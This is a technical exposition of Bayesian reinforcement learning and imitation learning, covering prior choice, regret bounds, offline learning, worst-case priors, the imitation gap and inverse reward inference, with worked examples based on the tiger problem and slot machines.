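Pure prediction always meets the third and fourth conditions. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast, and a wrong forecast today doesn't prevent a good one tomorrow. This helps explain why flat priors can work well in statistics and still fail when an agent has to act. For an agent that chooses its own data, a "grain of truth" in the prior is enough over a very long run only if the other conditions also hold. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the common view that it is enough on its own.

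### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Marcus Hutter made the long-run argument precise in 2002. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its average reward per step in each of them approaches the best achievable average as the agent's lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too, under every prior that gives each environment in the class positive weight. The policies may depend on the length of the lifetime.

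The proof uses a policy's shortfall in an environment, which is the best achievable average reward there minus the policy's own average reward.

1. Let *D* be the shortfall of the self-optimising policy, averaged over environments with the prior weights.
2. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average reward under the prior, so its average shortfall is at most *D*.
3. No shortfall is negative. If the true environment has weight *w*, then *w* times the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall there is also at most *D*.
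4. The shortfall in the true environment is therefore at most *D*/*w*.

As the lifetime grows, the average shortfall *D* shrinks to zero while the prior weight *w* stays the same, but the lifetime may have to be long before the guarantee is useful. If *w* is 1 in 100, a *D* of 0.001 guarantees only that the shortfall in the true environment is at most 0.1. If *w* is 1 in a million, the same guarantee requires *D* to fall to 0.0000001.

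The theorem also assumes that some policy does well in every environment in the class. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No policy does well in both environments, so *D* stays at 1/2 however long the agent lives.

Hutter showed that self-optimising policies exist for *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state. One such policy keeps trying every action in every state, but less and less often, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. Its estimates become accurate, while the share of time it spends exploring approaches zero. Bandits are the simplest case, with only one state.

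An average over a long lifetime can hide a serious loss. Consider a repeated tiger game where the tiger stays behind the same door. An agent that opens that door once and then collects the gold in 9,999 further rounds has an average shortfall of only 0.011 per round, so it is nearly perfect by the theorem's standard.

The agent that gives up on a slot machine after one failure does not contradict the theorem, even though bandits have no traps and its flat prior covers every success rate. For ergodic processes with discounting, Hutter's result requires the agent to become more patient over time, so that the number of future steps that carry substantial weight grows without limit. This agent has a discount factor of 0.9, which puts 99 per cent of the total weight on the first 44 steps, so it has little reason to learn for the distant future.

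### The price of a small prior weight

In Hutter's argument, the bound on lost reward is divided by the prior weight of the true environment, so a tiny weight can make the bound very large. In prediction, the bound on extra log loss is only the logarithm of one over that weight.

Suppose an agent has to guess the answers to a long series of yes-or-no questions. It has a million hypotheses, each of which fixes every answer, and one of them is true. The agent starts with a flat prior and always gives the answer with more posterior weight. Each wrong guess rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never ruled out and keeps its original weight of one millionth, so the agent can make at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces. With a trillion hypotheses, the limit is 39.

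The same reasoning separates harmless flat priors from harmful ones. A flat prior on a slot machine's success rate gives any sequence of 1,000 results at least 1/1,001 of the probability that the best-fitting fixed rate gives it. An agent that starts without knowing the rate therefore loses at most about 10 bits of predictive accuracy over the whole run. A prior flat over all sequences of 1,000 results gives the true sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then loses 1,000 bits, one for every result, so it has learned nothing.

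In the tiger problem, each growl multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the side the growl came from by 0.85/0.15. On average, the log odds move towards the truth by 0.7 × ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.21 per growl. An agent that starts with odds of a thousand to one against the truth needs about 6 growls on average to return to even odds, and one that starts at a million to one needs about 11. These figures apply only if the agent hears the growls, and when it chooses its own actions, an agent this confident opens a door at once instead of listening.

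A flat prior can perform much worse when the data depend on actions. If a lock has a million equally likely codes, each failed attempt rules out only one, so opening it takes about 500,000 attempts on average. The number of attempts doesn't scale with the logarithm of the number of codes, because no attempt can rule out half of them.

Russo and Van Roy proved a bound for Thompson sampling that depends on both the agent's initial uncertainty and the number of machines. With *K* machines, *T* plays and rewards between 0 and 1, regret averaged over the prior is at most √(*KTE*/2). *E* is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which machine is best, which equals the average natural logarithm of one over the prior probability given to the best machine. For 10 machines and 1,000 plays, a prior that gives each machine an equal chance of being best has an entropy of 2.3, so the bound is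 107 points. With better initial information and an entropy of 0.5, the bound is 50. Ignorance therefore roughly doubles the bound in this example, while the factor *K* accounts for having to try the machines. Regret in a particular environment can exceed the bound, which holds only on average over the prior.

### When the prior is slightly wrong

Simchowitz and colleagues study agents that face many short tasks. Each task comes from a true distribution, which may differ from the agent's prior. They measure the prior's error by the *total-variation distance* *e*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each task lasts *H* steps, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2*H*²*e* fewer points per task than Thompson sampling with the right one.

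The squared horizon comes from two effects. At each step, the error in the prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2*e* on average, so the chance that the two agents ever choose differently over *H* steps is at most 2*He*. Once they do, their scores can differ by as much as *H* points.

For tasks of ten steps, an error of 0.01 lowers the score by at most 2 of the 10 available points. At an error of 0.05, the bound reaches all 10 points and is uninformative. In general, this happens once *e* reaches 1/(2*H*), which is only 0.0005 for 1,000 steps. A better proof could not remove the squared horizon, because Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which Thompson sampling loses about *H*²*e*/2. Their construction needs a very small error and many more machines than steps.

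The result extends to other methods that act on samples from the posterior, but the bound grows with the number of samples they use. It does not cover exact Bayes-optimal planning, where a tiny change in the prior can switch the best action. But the two actions then have almost the same value, so switching loses little value. For any fixed policy, the expected return under the two priors differs by at most *He*, so the policy that is Bayes-optimal for the wrong prior loses at most 2*He* under the right one. With ten steps and an error of 0.01, that is 0.2 points instead of 2.

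Neither bound helps much with a flat prior in a single real environment. The true distribution puts all its weight on that environment, so if the agent's prior gives that environment a weight of *w*, the distance is 1 − *w*, which is close to 1 for any broad prior. Both bounds then exceed the most the agent could lose. They are useful to a designer who has a good estimate of the task distribution and wants to know how much the remaining error matters.

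A flat prior can still produce sensible behaviour when these bounds are uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 slot machines, 16 possible tasks and runs of ten steps. Four tasks each had a probability of 9/40, and the other twelve each had 1/120. A flat prior over the 16 tasks is 0.65 away from this distribution, far beyond the range where either bound applies.

Four of the machines never paid much but quickly revealed which task the agent was in. An agent that planned one step ahead chose the action it expected to improve its next choice most. Even under the flat prior, it started with one of these four, though it picked among them evenly. With the true prior, it nearly always picked the one that almost always revealed the task. Thompson sampling never played any of the four under either prior, because none of them was the best machine in any task. With the true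 prior, the planning agent did much better than every version of Thompson sampling.

In this experiment, the flat prior was wrong about how common each task was, but it included every task and correctly described what each machine would reveal. Such a prior can make an agent slower without removing its reason to look for information.

A designer can also replace a flat prior with a distribution estimated from earlier tasks. For slot machines that pay 1 or 0, with success rates drawn independently from certain standard distributions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of tasks required grows as 1/*e*², so halving the error *e* takes four times as many tasks.

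How much the designer has to learn depends on the problem. In another experiment, six machines formed two groups of three, with closely related payouts within each group. An agent that learned only the average payouts, and wrongly assumed the machines were unrelated, levelled off well below one that also learned the relationships. After 5,000 exploratory runs, the second agent performed nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior.

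### Learning from logged data

When exploration is expensive or dangerous, earlier data can partly substitute for a good prior. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows and colleagues present SOReL, a method that starts with a prior over models of the environment and updates it on a log of *N* recorded transitions. It then trains a policy to be Bayes-optimal with the resulting posterior as its new prior. Even if the original prior is flat, the agent never has to act on it alone.

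Their central quantity, the *posterior information loss* (PIL), measures how badly the posterior predicts what happens next. For one state and action, a model's error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true distribution of outcomes and the model's, which is the average information lost by using the model in place of the truth. The PIL averages this error over the models in the posterior and over the states and actions that a policy would encounter. Errors at states that the policy reaches early count for more because they affect everything that follows.

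Fellows and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2*R* √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ)))

where *R* is the largest possible regret, and the PIL is for whichever policy makes the bound largest. At γ = 0.99, a PIL of 0.0001 guarantees regret of at most 20 per cent of *R*. At 0.003, the bound already exceeds *R*, so it guarantees nothing. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.82 when the truth is 0.85 has an error of about 0.0032. The guarantee therefore requires a very accurate model, although actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

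A second theorem shows that, for a model with *d* parameters and *N* transitions of data, expected regret is at most of order √(*d*/((1 − γ)*N*)), so halving the bound takes four times as much data. If the unknown constant in the exact formula equals 1, a model with 100 parameters at γ = 0.99 needs about 35,000 transitions before the bound falls below the largest possible regret, and about 4 million before it falls to 10 per cent of that maximum.

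The prior has no effect on this rate, provided it is smooth and gives positive density to every parameter value. Fellows and colleagues state that a uniform prior over a bounded set of parameters qualifies. Until the data begin to outweigh the prior, however, the bound stays flat, and a confident but badly wrong prior can lead to nearly the maximum regret.

The theorem needs further assumptions, which correspond closely to the five conditions:

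- One setting of the model's parameters must match the true environment exactly. Fellows and colleagues call this their strictest assumption. If the model can only approximate the truth, their extended theorem leaves a residual regret in the bound that no amount of data removes.
- The likelihood must have clear, isolated peaks at the best parameter values, so that the data can single them out.
- The log must cover the relevant states and actions well enough for averages over it to converge to the right values. This replaces the requirement that the agent collect its own data.

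A designer cannot calculate the PIL exactly, because it depends on the true environment. For models with Gaussian predictions, the PIL splits into the error of the average prediction and the disagreement among the models in the posterior. Fellows and colleagues estimate the error on a held-out part of the log and the disagreement from separately trained networks. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the posterior is overconfident. But this check uses states from the log, so it could miss errors in states that only the new policy would visit.

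The method was tested on two simple control tasks and three simulated robots. The policy learned entirely from logs, and its predicted return was then compared with its actual return. The baseline was fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's return from recorded data.

| Simulated robot | Average error of SOReL's prediction | Average error of fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 120 | 470 |
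| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

The Half-Cheetah figures include only the log sizes for which the check showed a well-calibrated posterior. With smaller logs, the predictions covered a wide range, and the check correctly identified them as unreliable. On one part of the Half-Cheetah data, the learned policy earned nearly 1.5 times the return of the best of the policies that produced the log.

These results are encouraging for a method that does not explore before deployment, but the logs were favourable. Fellows and colleagues deliberately included poor, medium and expert behaviour, and they explain that the data must cover all three without an informative prior. For the comparison in the table, they also reset the policy's memory at every step, so those figures don't measure how an agent performs when it keeps learning after deployment.

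When the log covers only a small part of what the agent could do, Fellows and colleagues recommend a pessimistic prior or some other way to keep the policy close to the data. Suppose hospital records cover doses of a drug between 10 and 50 milligrams. A flat prior over the effect of 200 milligrams might make that dose seem worth trying. Under a pessimistic prior, the agent expects untested doses to work badly, so it stays within the recorded range. It will also avoid a better treatment if the records omit it. Fellows and colleagues do not test this remedy with SOReL, and they acknowledge that methods with built-in pessimism can beat theirs on standard benchmarks, where the data usually have narrow coverage.

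### Priors chosen for the worst case

A designer who doesn't trust a flat prior can look for one that prepares the agent for unfavourable environments. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice as a game in which nature picks a prior to make the agent do badly, and the agent picks a policy without seeing nature's choice.

If nature minimised the agent's return, it could choose a world where every reward is zero. All policies do equally well in that world, so the agent learns nothing by preparing for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore let nature maximise regret, which is zero in such a world. They prove that, for a finite set of environments and a fixed number of steps, the game has a solution in which neither side would gain from knowing the other's choice first. It is an open question whether the same holds for some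 common infinite families of priors.

Sometimes the worst-case prior is flat. If the only unknown in the tiger problem is the tiger's location, the worst-case prior gives the two doors even odds. The policy of listening until one side leads by three has a regret of 4.8 whichever door hides the tiger. An agent that starts out 99 per cent sure of one door has no regret if it is right and a regret of 110 if it is wrong.

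In other problems the two priors differ. For two slot machines that pay 1 or 0, with a discount factor of 0.9, Kleine Buening and colleagues found a worst-case prior that puts about 13 per cent of its probability on success rates below 0.1 and the same on rates above 0.9, so it lies between the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior. With more machines or a higher discount factor, the worst-case prior moves towards the middle, so no single prior is the worst for every bandit.

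Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared policies on five sets of 16 randomly generated environments. The worst-case policy had clearly lower maximum regret than the policy that was Bayes-optimal under a flat prior. In a larger experiment, with environments of five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they alternated between improving the policy and changing the prior to increase the policy's regret. They then tested the resulting policy under six priors, including the flat one and one concentrated on a single standard test problem. The worst-case policy was the most robust overall, but it was only an approximate solution, with no guarantee for other priors.

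The designer still has to choose the set of possible environments. The resulting policy can also give up reward in likely environments to reduce regret in unlikely ones.

### Planning against a set of hypotheses

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes the condition that the prior must give weight to the truth. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, so it can be correct without describing the environment completely. For example, it can specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero without assigning probabilities to the other digits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over the set.

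If the agent updated such a set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution and then looked for the new worst case, it could abandon a plan that had been best at the start. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution. One tracks the probability the distribution gave to the observations so far, and the other tracks the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur.

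This kind of caution loses little reward in a small version of the tiger problem where the agent knows only that its hearing accuracy is between 0.65 and 0.95. Without discounting, the plan with the best worst-case average is to listen until one side leads by four. If the accuracy is really 0.65, this plan averages −9.8, which is 2.4 points better than the −12.2 from stopping at a lead of three. If the accuracy is 0.85, as in the usual problem, the cautious plan averages 4.2, which is 1 point worse than the 5.2 from stopping at three.

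Planning for the worst case gives up far more return if the set also includes an accuracy of 0.5. Growls are useless at that accuracy, so the best worst-case plan is to open a door at random, for an expected return of −45. An agent with a flat prior from 0.5 to 1 still listens, because it gives most of its weight to accuracies at which listening helps. The earlier bandit experiment with infra-Bayesian agents showed a similar trade-off.

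We can also compare the three approaches on an unknown that the agent never observes. Suppose the hearing accuracy is 0.85 again, but the designer knows only that the penalty for each listen is between 0 and 100. Under a flat prior, the average penalty is 50, so the agent opens a door at random. An agent that plans for the lowest possible return assumes a penalty of 100 and also opens a door at random.

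Minimising the largest regret leads to a different policy. Opening a door at random has a regret of 55 if the listening penalty is 0, while listening once and then opening the more promising door has a regret of 61.5 if the penalty is 100. An agent that listens once in 55 per cent of runs and opens at random in the rest limits its expected regret to about 34 in both cases. The worst-case prior puts 61.5 per cent of its weight on a penalty of 0 and the rest on 100, so the two plans have equal expected regret.

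| Approach | Expected return if the penalty is 1 | Expected return if the penalty is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | −45 | −45 |
| Best worst-case return | −45 | −45 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | −24 | −79 |
| Penalty known | 5 | −45 |

Minimising regret recovers some of the benefit of listening when the penalty is 1 but loses heavily when it is 100. No approach comes close to the best return in the actual problem, because the agent receives no data about the penalty. To do better, the designer needs to know more about the penalty before the agent starts.

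## What demonstrations alone can and cannot teach

A designer who doesn't know the penalty for listening could try to infer it from recordings of someone who handles the problem well. The simplest way to use such recordings is *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from what has happened so far, then acts on its predictions.

Learning from demonstrations needs no reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that rewards are hard to design, that an optimiser can exploit mistakes in them, and that exploration in reinforcement learning may be costly or unsafe. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify a precise reward and unwise to experiment, but easy to watch experts. An agent that only imitates also has no goal of its own that could lead it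 to an unusual and harmful plan. If the demonstrator almost never does something, an accurate imitator should almost never do it either.

### A copier that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, made that last claim precise. Their imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never restarts, and it can hand any decision to the demonstrator. It begins with a prior over models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action after every history. At each step:

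1. The imitator ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps every model whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act, and updates its beliefs on the result.

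Suppose the imitator has kept two models. One gives a 90 per cent chance of turning left and a 10 per cent chance of turning right, and the other gives 60 and 40 per cent. The imitator then has a 60 per cent chance of turning left, a 10 per cent chance of turning right, and the remaining 30 per cent chance of asking.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would choose it. The total probability of any action, including when the imitator asks, is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking. If the first model in the example is correct, the total probability of turning right is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with the demonstrator's 0.1.

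Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is that model's prior weight. They also proved that the sum of θ³ over the imitator's lifetime has a finite expected value, so the imitator asks less and less often. For runs in which the imitator never drops the true model, their main theorem bounds an event's probability under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator. In those runs, an event that the demonstrator would never cause also has probability zero under the imitator.

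The limit is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. For example, with two actions, 1,000 steps, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, and α = 0.01, the limit falls below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 34,000 zeros after the decimal point.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human adviser it was copying. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, and there was a request in about 12,000 of them. The imitator asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

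The theorems require that one of the imitator's models match the demonstrator exactly. The designer must also set α well below that model's prior weight without knowing which model it is. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. The main theorem also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

A small prior weight can also make the imitator ask very often. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented the paper's method, described a hard case with *N* equally likely models, only one of them correct, and *N* risky decisions. At one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one wrong model disagrees with the correct one, so asking eliminates just that model. The imitator therefore has to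 ask every time, which means a million questions if the true model has a prior weight of one in a million.

Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator never acts at random. If the dangerous models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, that is roughly 10,000. A coauthor replied that the hard case is unrealistic, because most wrong models would disagree with the demonstrator early on and a few questions would eliminate many of them at once.

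### How small errors grow

A copier that cannot ask for help may not recover from a mistake. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell considered a copier that makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator meets. If it can lose up to 1 point per step, it loses at most about *T*²ε points over *T* steps. The limit grows with the square of *T* because a mistake can happen at any step and can lead to a situation that no recording covers, where the copier may do badly for the rest of the run. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 10 out of 100 points for a run of 100 steps and all 1,000 points for a run of 1,000 steps.

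This result encouraged researchers to let the copier act during training and have the demonstrator label the situations it reached. With DAgger, the best known method of this kind, the limit grows only in proportion to *T*, provided mistakes are easy to recover from.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do better than the classical limit suggests. The improvement comes from counting whole runs instead of steps. Suppose the demonstrator never acts at random, and the copier chooses among a million policies that include the demonstrator's own. A policy that would depart from the demonstrator's actions in 2 per cent of runs has only about two chances in a billion of matching 1,000 recorded runs. The chance that any of the million policies is this bad and still matches every recording is therefore below 0.2 per cent. So the copier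 almost certainly behaves exactly like the demonstrator in at least 98 per cent of its runs, however long they are.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copier's loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the length of the run. The loss can still grow quadratically if the demonstrator acts at random, or if the copier learns a separate policy for each time step and so has more to learn in a longer run.

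Robots are harder to copy because their actions are continuous. A copier can come close to the force a demonstrator applied to a joint but cannot match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. In their construction, the recordings don't show which of two systems the copier is controlling, and the behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other. The proof covers every copier whose policy is smooth and deterministic, whatever algorithm trained it.

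More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can reduce the problem. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors over *T* steps can grow as 2ᵀ for a policy that looks only at the current state, but only as (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) for one that commits to *k* actions at a time. For 20 steps and *k* = 4, these factors are about a million and 3,000. A policy that picks single actions from slightly outdated states gets the same improvement, so the benefit does not depend on committing to a sequence. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that errors grow only linearly if the system is stable and the learned policy satisfies a continuity condition.

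Demonstrators make mistakes too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a copier that should match a good expert but sees only a noisy version of that expert, in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. If noise determines 10 per cent of the actions, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the number of recordings the copier needs by about 190. If the copier can instead ask the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds of questions grows at most fourfold. Recordings from many people also mix different levels of skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Imitating the Imperfect* that treating everyone as a perfect expert can make the copier unsafe.

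The result with 1,000 recorded runs assumed that the copier could learn the demonstrator's policy. This assumption fails when the demonstrator acts on information that the copier cannot see. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, without this assumption, an efficient method is unlikely to avoid an error factor proportional to the length of the run in the worst case.

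### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model that imitates an expert can draw false conclusions from its own actions when the expert knows something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

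This mistake can reinforce itself over many steps. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The copier starts by giving each machine a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

Suppose the copier plays the third machine and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability it assigns to that machine rises to 33 per cent, because it treats the choice as the expert's, and an expert's choice is stronger evidence for the machine than the loss is against it. Each further losing play then doubles the odds of that machine against any other. Without this mistake, the first loss would lower the probability to 8 per cent. In two of three sample runs of 20 plays, copiers that made the mistake settled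 on a wrong machine.

The copier should treat its own actions as *interventions*, which change what happens next but carry no information about the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues show that the resulting policy is Thompson sampling, which found the best machine in all three of their sample runs.

More data and larger models do not remove this bias. Training can remove it if the expert can say what they would have done at each point in the copier's own runs. With only a fixed set of recordings, the designer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues describe finding a general way to do this as an open problem.

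### The imitation gap

The expert in the tiger problem can see through the doors, and it opens the left one in half of the recordings and the right one in the other half. The copier cannot see the tiger, so nothing it observes explains the difference. As Vuorio and colleagues point out, it models the expert's choice as random and chooses at random itself. It opens the tiger's door half the time and averages −45, while the expert earns 10 in every run.

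Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this kind of mismatch between teacher and student an *imitation gap*. They prove that perfect imitation gives each action the probability

π(*a* | *o*) = average of the expert's π(*a* | *s*) over all true states *s* that look like *o*

where *o* is what the copier observes and the average uses the frequency of each state in training. At the start of the tiger problem, the two possible states look the same. The expert opens the left door with probability 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so the copier opens it with probability 1/2.

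More recordings only make this average more precise. After ten recordings, the copier might estimate that the expert opens the left door 40 per cent of the time, and after ten million it would estimate very close to 50 per cent. Its average reward is −45 in both cases. None of the recordings contains a growl, so they don't show what to do after hearing one. A larger network or a longer memory doesn't help, because nothing the copier observes before its first action reveals where the tiger is.

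An imitator that can ask for help may still fail. Suppose the imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues plays many rounds, with the tiger behind a random door each time. Its models of the expert all come to give each door a probability of one half, and because their predictions match, the imitator almost stops asking. It then meets the tiger in about half of its rounds, although the expert never does. This is consistent with their theorem, which assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. That assumption fails here, because opening the left door always leads to the gold when the expert does it, but only half the time when the imitator does.

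A less informed expert would be a better teacher. If the demonstrator also had to listen, the recordings would show someone listening until one side led by three growls, and a copier that remembered the growls could earn the full 4.9. Weihs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid world, where a student that could see only nearby squares learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closer to its own.

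### Remedies that use the true reward

Many earlier remedies give the learner the true reward during training. One is to copy the expert first and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues give an example where this is worse than not copying at all.

An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long secret code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, in a random order each time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. An agent trained to copy the expert doesn't know which door that is, so it opens one of the three at random and averages −2/3, although it could get 1 every time by learning the code. When reinforcement learning begins, this agent has to unlearn its habit of ignoring the door with the code and then enter the whole code by luck.

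Weihs and colleagues instead adjust how much the student copies in each situation. They train a second network by pure imitation, using only what the student can see. Where this network closely reproduces the teacher's actions, the student mostly copies the teacher. Elsewhere, the student mostly learns from the reward. At the start of the tiger problem, the second network would assign each door a 50 per cent probability while the teacher was certain which to open, so the student would learn from the reward and could discover that listening increases it. Across a range of tasks, this method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and simpler combinations of the two.

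Copying a better-informed expert can work well if the learner can nearly work out the hidden facts for itself. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decodability error* as one minus the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to the most likely state. If the total reward is at most 1 and the learner's beliefs are exact, copying loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the run. In the tiger problem, the error before listening is 0.5, the highest possible with two doors.

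A walking robot's recent camera images usually show most of what its teacher knows. In Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walkers, copying the teacher became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the walkers' movements. Training the teacher with extra noise could make it more useful to copy.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can use. In one of its tasks, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and the student sees only three squares in front of it. The student has to turn to look around, which an unrestricted teacher never needs to do. *RAIL* trains two encoders, one for each set of observations, to produce matching outputs for the same situation. The teacher then learns to act from these outputs alone. The reward trains the teacher's policy but not the encoders, which would otherwise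 start to carry information that only the teacher has.

Language models can face the same gap when they learn from a copy of themselves that is given the answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on partial solutions from failed attempts. The model reached the correct answer 37 per cent of the time by itself and 77 per cent with the reference solution in view. But the student is never given that solution, so at best it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the possible solutions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, considers the teacher's private information riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

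*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from the advice of a teacher that always succeeds when working alone. The task is to write a string of identical bits. The student starts by choosing each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that bit at every position. Given the bits that come before it, each recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student keeps choosing at random. The student could have learned the task by copying the teacher's own finished strings, where every bit after the first matches the one before.

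### Why inferring the reward does not settle it

When nobody can supply the true reward, an agent could try to infer it from an expert's demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the agent knew how good the gold was and how bad the tiger was, it could work out for itself that it should listen. But demonstrations that determine the expert's behaviour may not determine the reward, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the errors in behaviour and reward separately.

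In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.99, an expert who can see the tiger opens the door with the gold at once under all four of these sets of rewards:

| Gold | Tiger | Each listen | Best policy for an agent that cannot see the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | −1 | Listen until one side leads by three |
| 10 | −100 | 0 | Listen until one side leads by four |
| 10 | −100 | −60 | Open a door at random |
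| 10 | 9 | −1 | Open a door at random |

The first row is the true reward, but the recordings would be identical in all four cases. They show only that the gold is better than the tiger, and that an expert who already knows the gold's location gains nothing by listening first.

A common way to narrow down the possible rewards is to assume that the expert sometimes errs, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the model that Vuorio and colleagues use, the inferred rewards depend on the *temperature*, a number that sets how random the expert is. Suppose the expert opens the correct door in 99 per cent of recordings. The inferred difference in reward between the gold and the tiger is then ln 99, or about 4.6, times the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the tiger seems 4.6 points worse than the gold, and at 20 it seems 92 points worse. With a penalty of 1 point per listen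 and no discounting, an agent using the first estimate listens once, while an agent using the second listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other.

If the expert never listens, its mistakes give no information about the penalty for listening. Vuorio and colleagues note that inference methods can penalise every unvisited state equally. If a method makes listening look as bad as meeting the tiger, the agent opens a door at random, just as the copier does. Vuorio and colleagues add a prior to supply the missing reward.

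## Adding Bayes-optimal planning to demonstrations

Vuorio and colleagues combine inverse reinforcement learning with Bayes-optimal planning in a method they call the *Bayesian solution to the imitation gap*, or BIG. An agent using BIG can take actions that do not appear in any demonstration, such as listening in the tiger problem.

The motivating example is a robot that learns fruit picking from recordings of human pickers. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, so they don't need to look at it from every side. A robot without a sense of touch does need to look, but the recordings never show anyone doing that.

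### Inferring the expert's rewards

BIG treats the hidden fact, such as the tiger's location, as a *context* that varies from run to run, while the rewards stay the same. The expert knows the context of each run, but the recordings don't include it. The agent also has a simulator, which draws contexts with the right frequencies but shows neither the context nor any rewards.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to infer a probability distribution over reward functions. BIG extends this inference to experts who act in different hidden contexts.

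Vuorio and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the tiger problem each state has its own feature, so the weights ω are simply the rewards of the states. For every action, a network learns the *successor features* Ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after that action. The value of action *a* in state *s* and context θ is then

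*Q*(*s*, *a*, θ) = Ψ(*s*, *a*, θ) · ω

This saves computation, because evaluating the same behaviour under new rewards takes only a multiplication. The model of the expert makes better actions more likely:

*P*(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*, θ)/α)

Here α is the expert's temperature.

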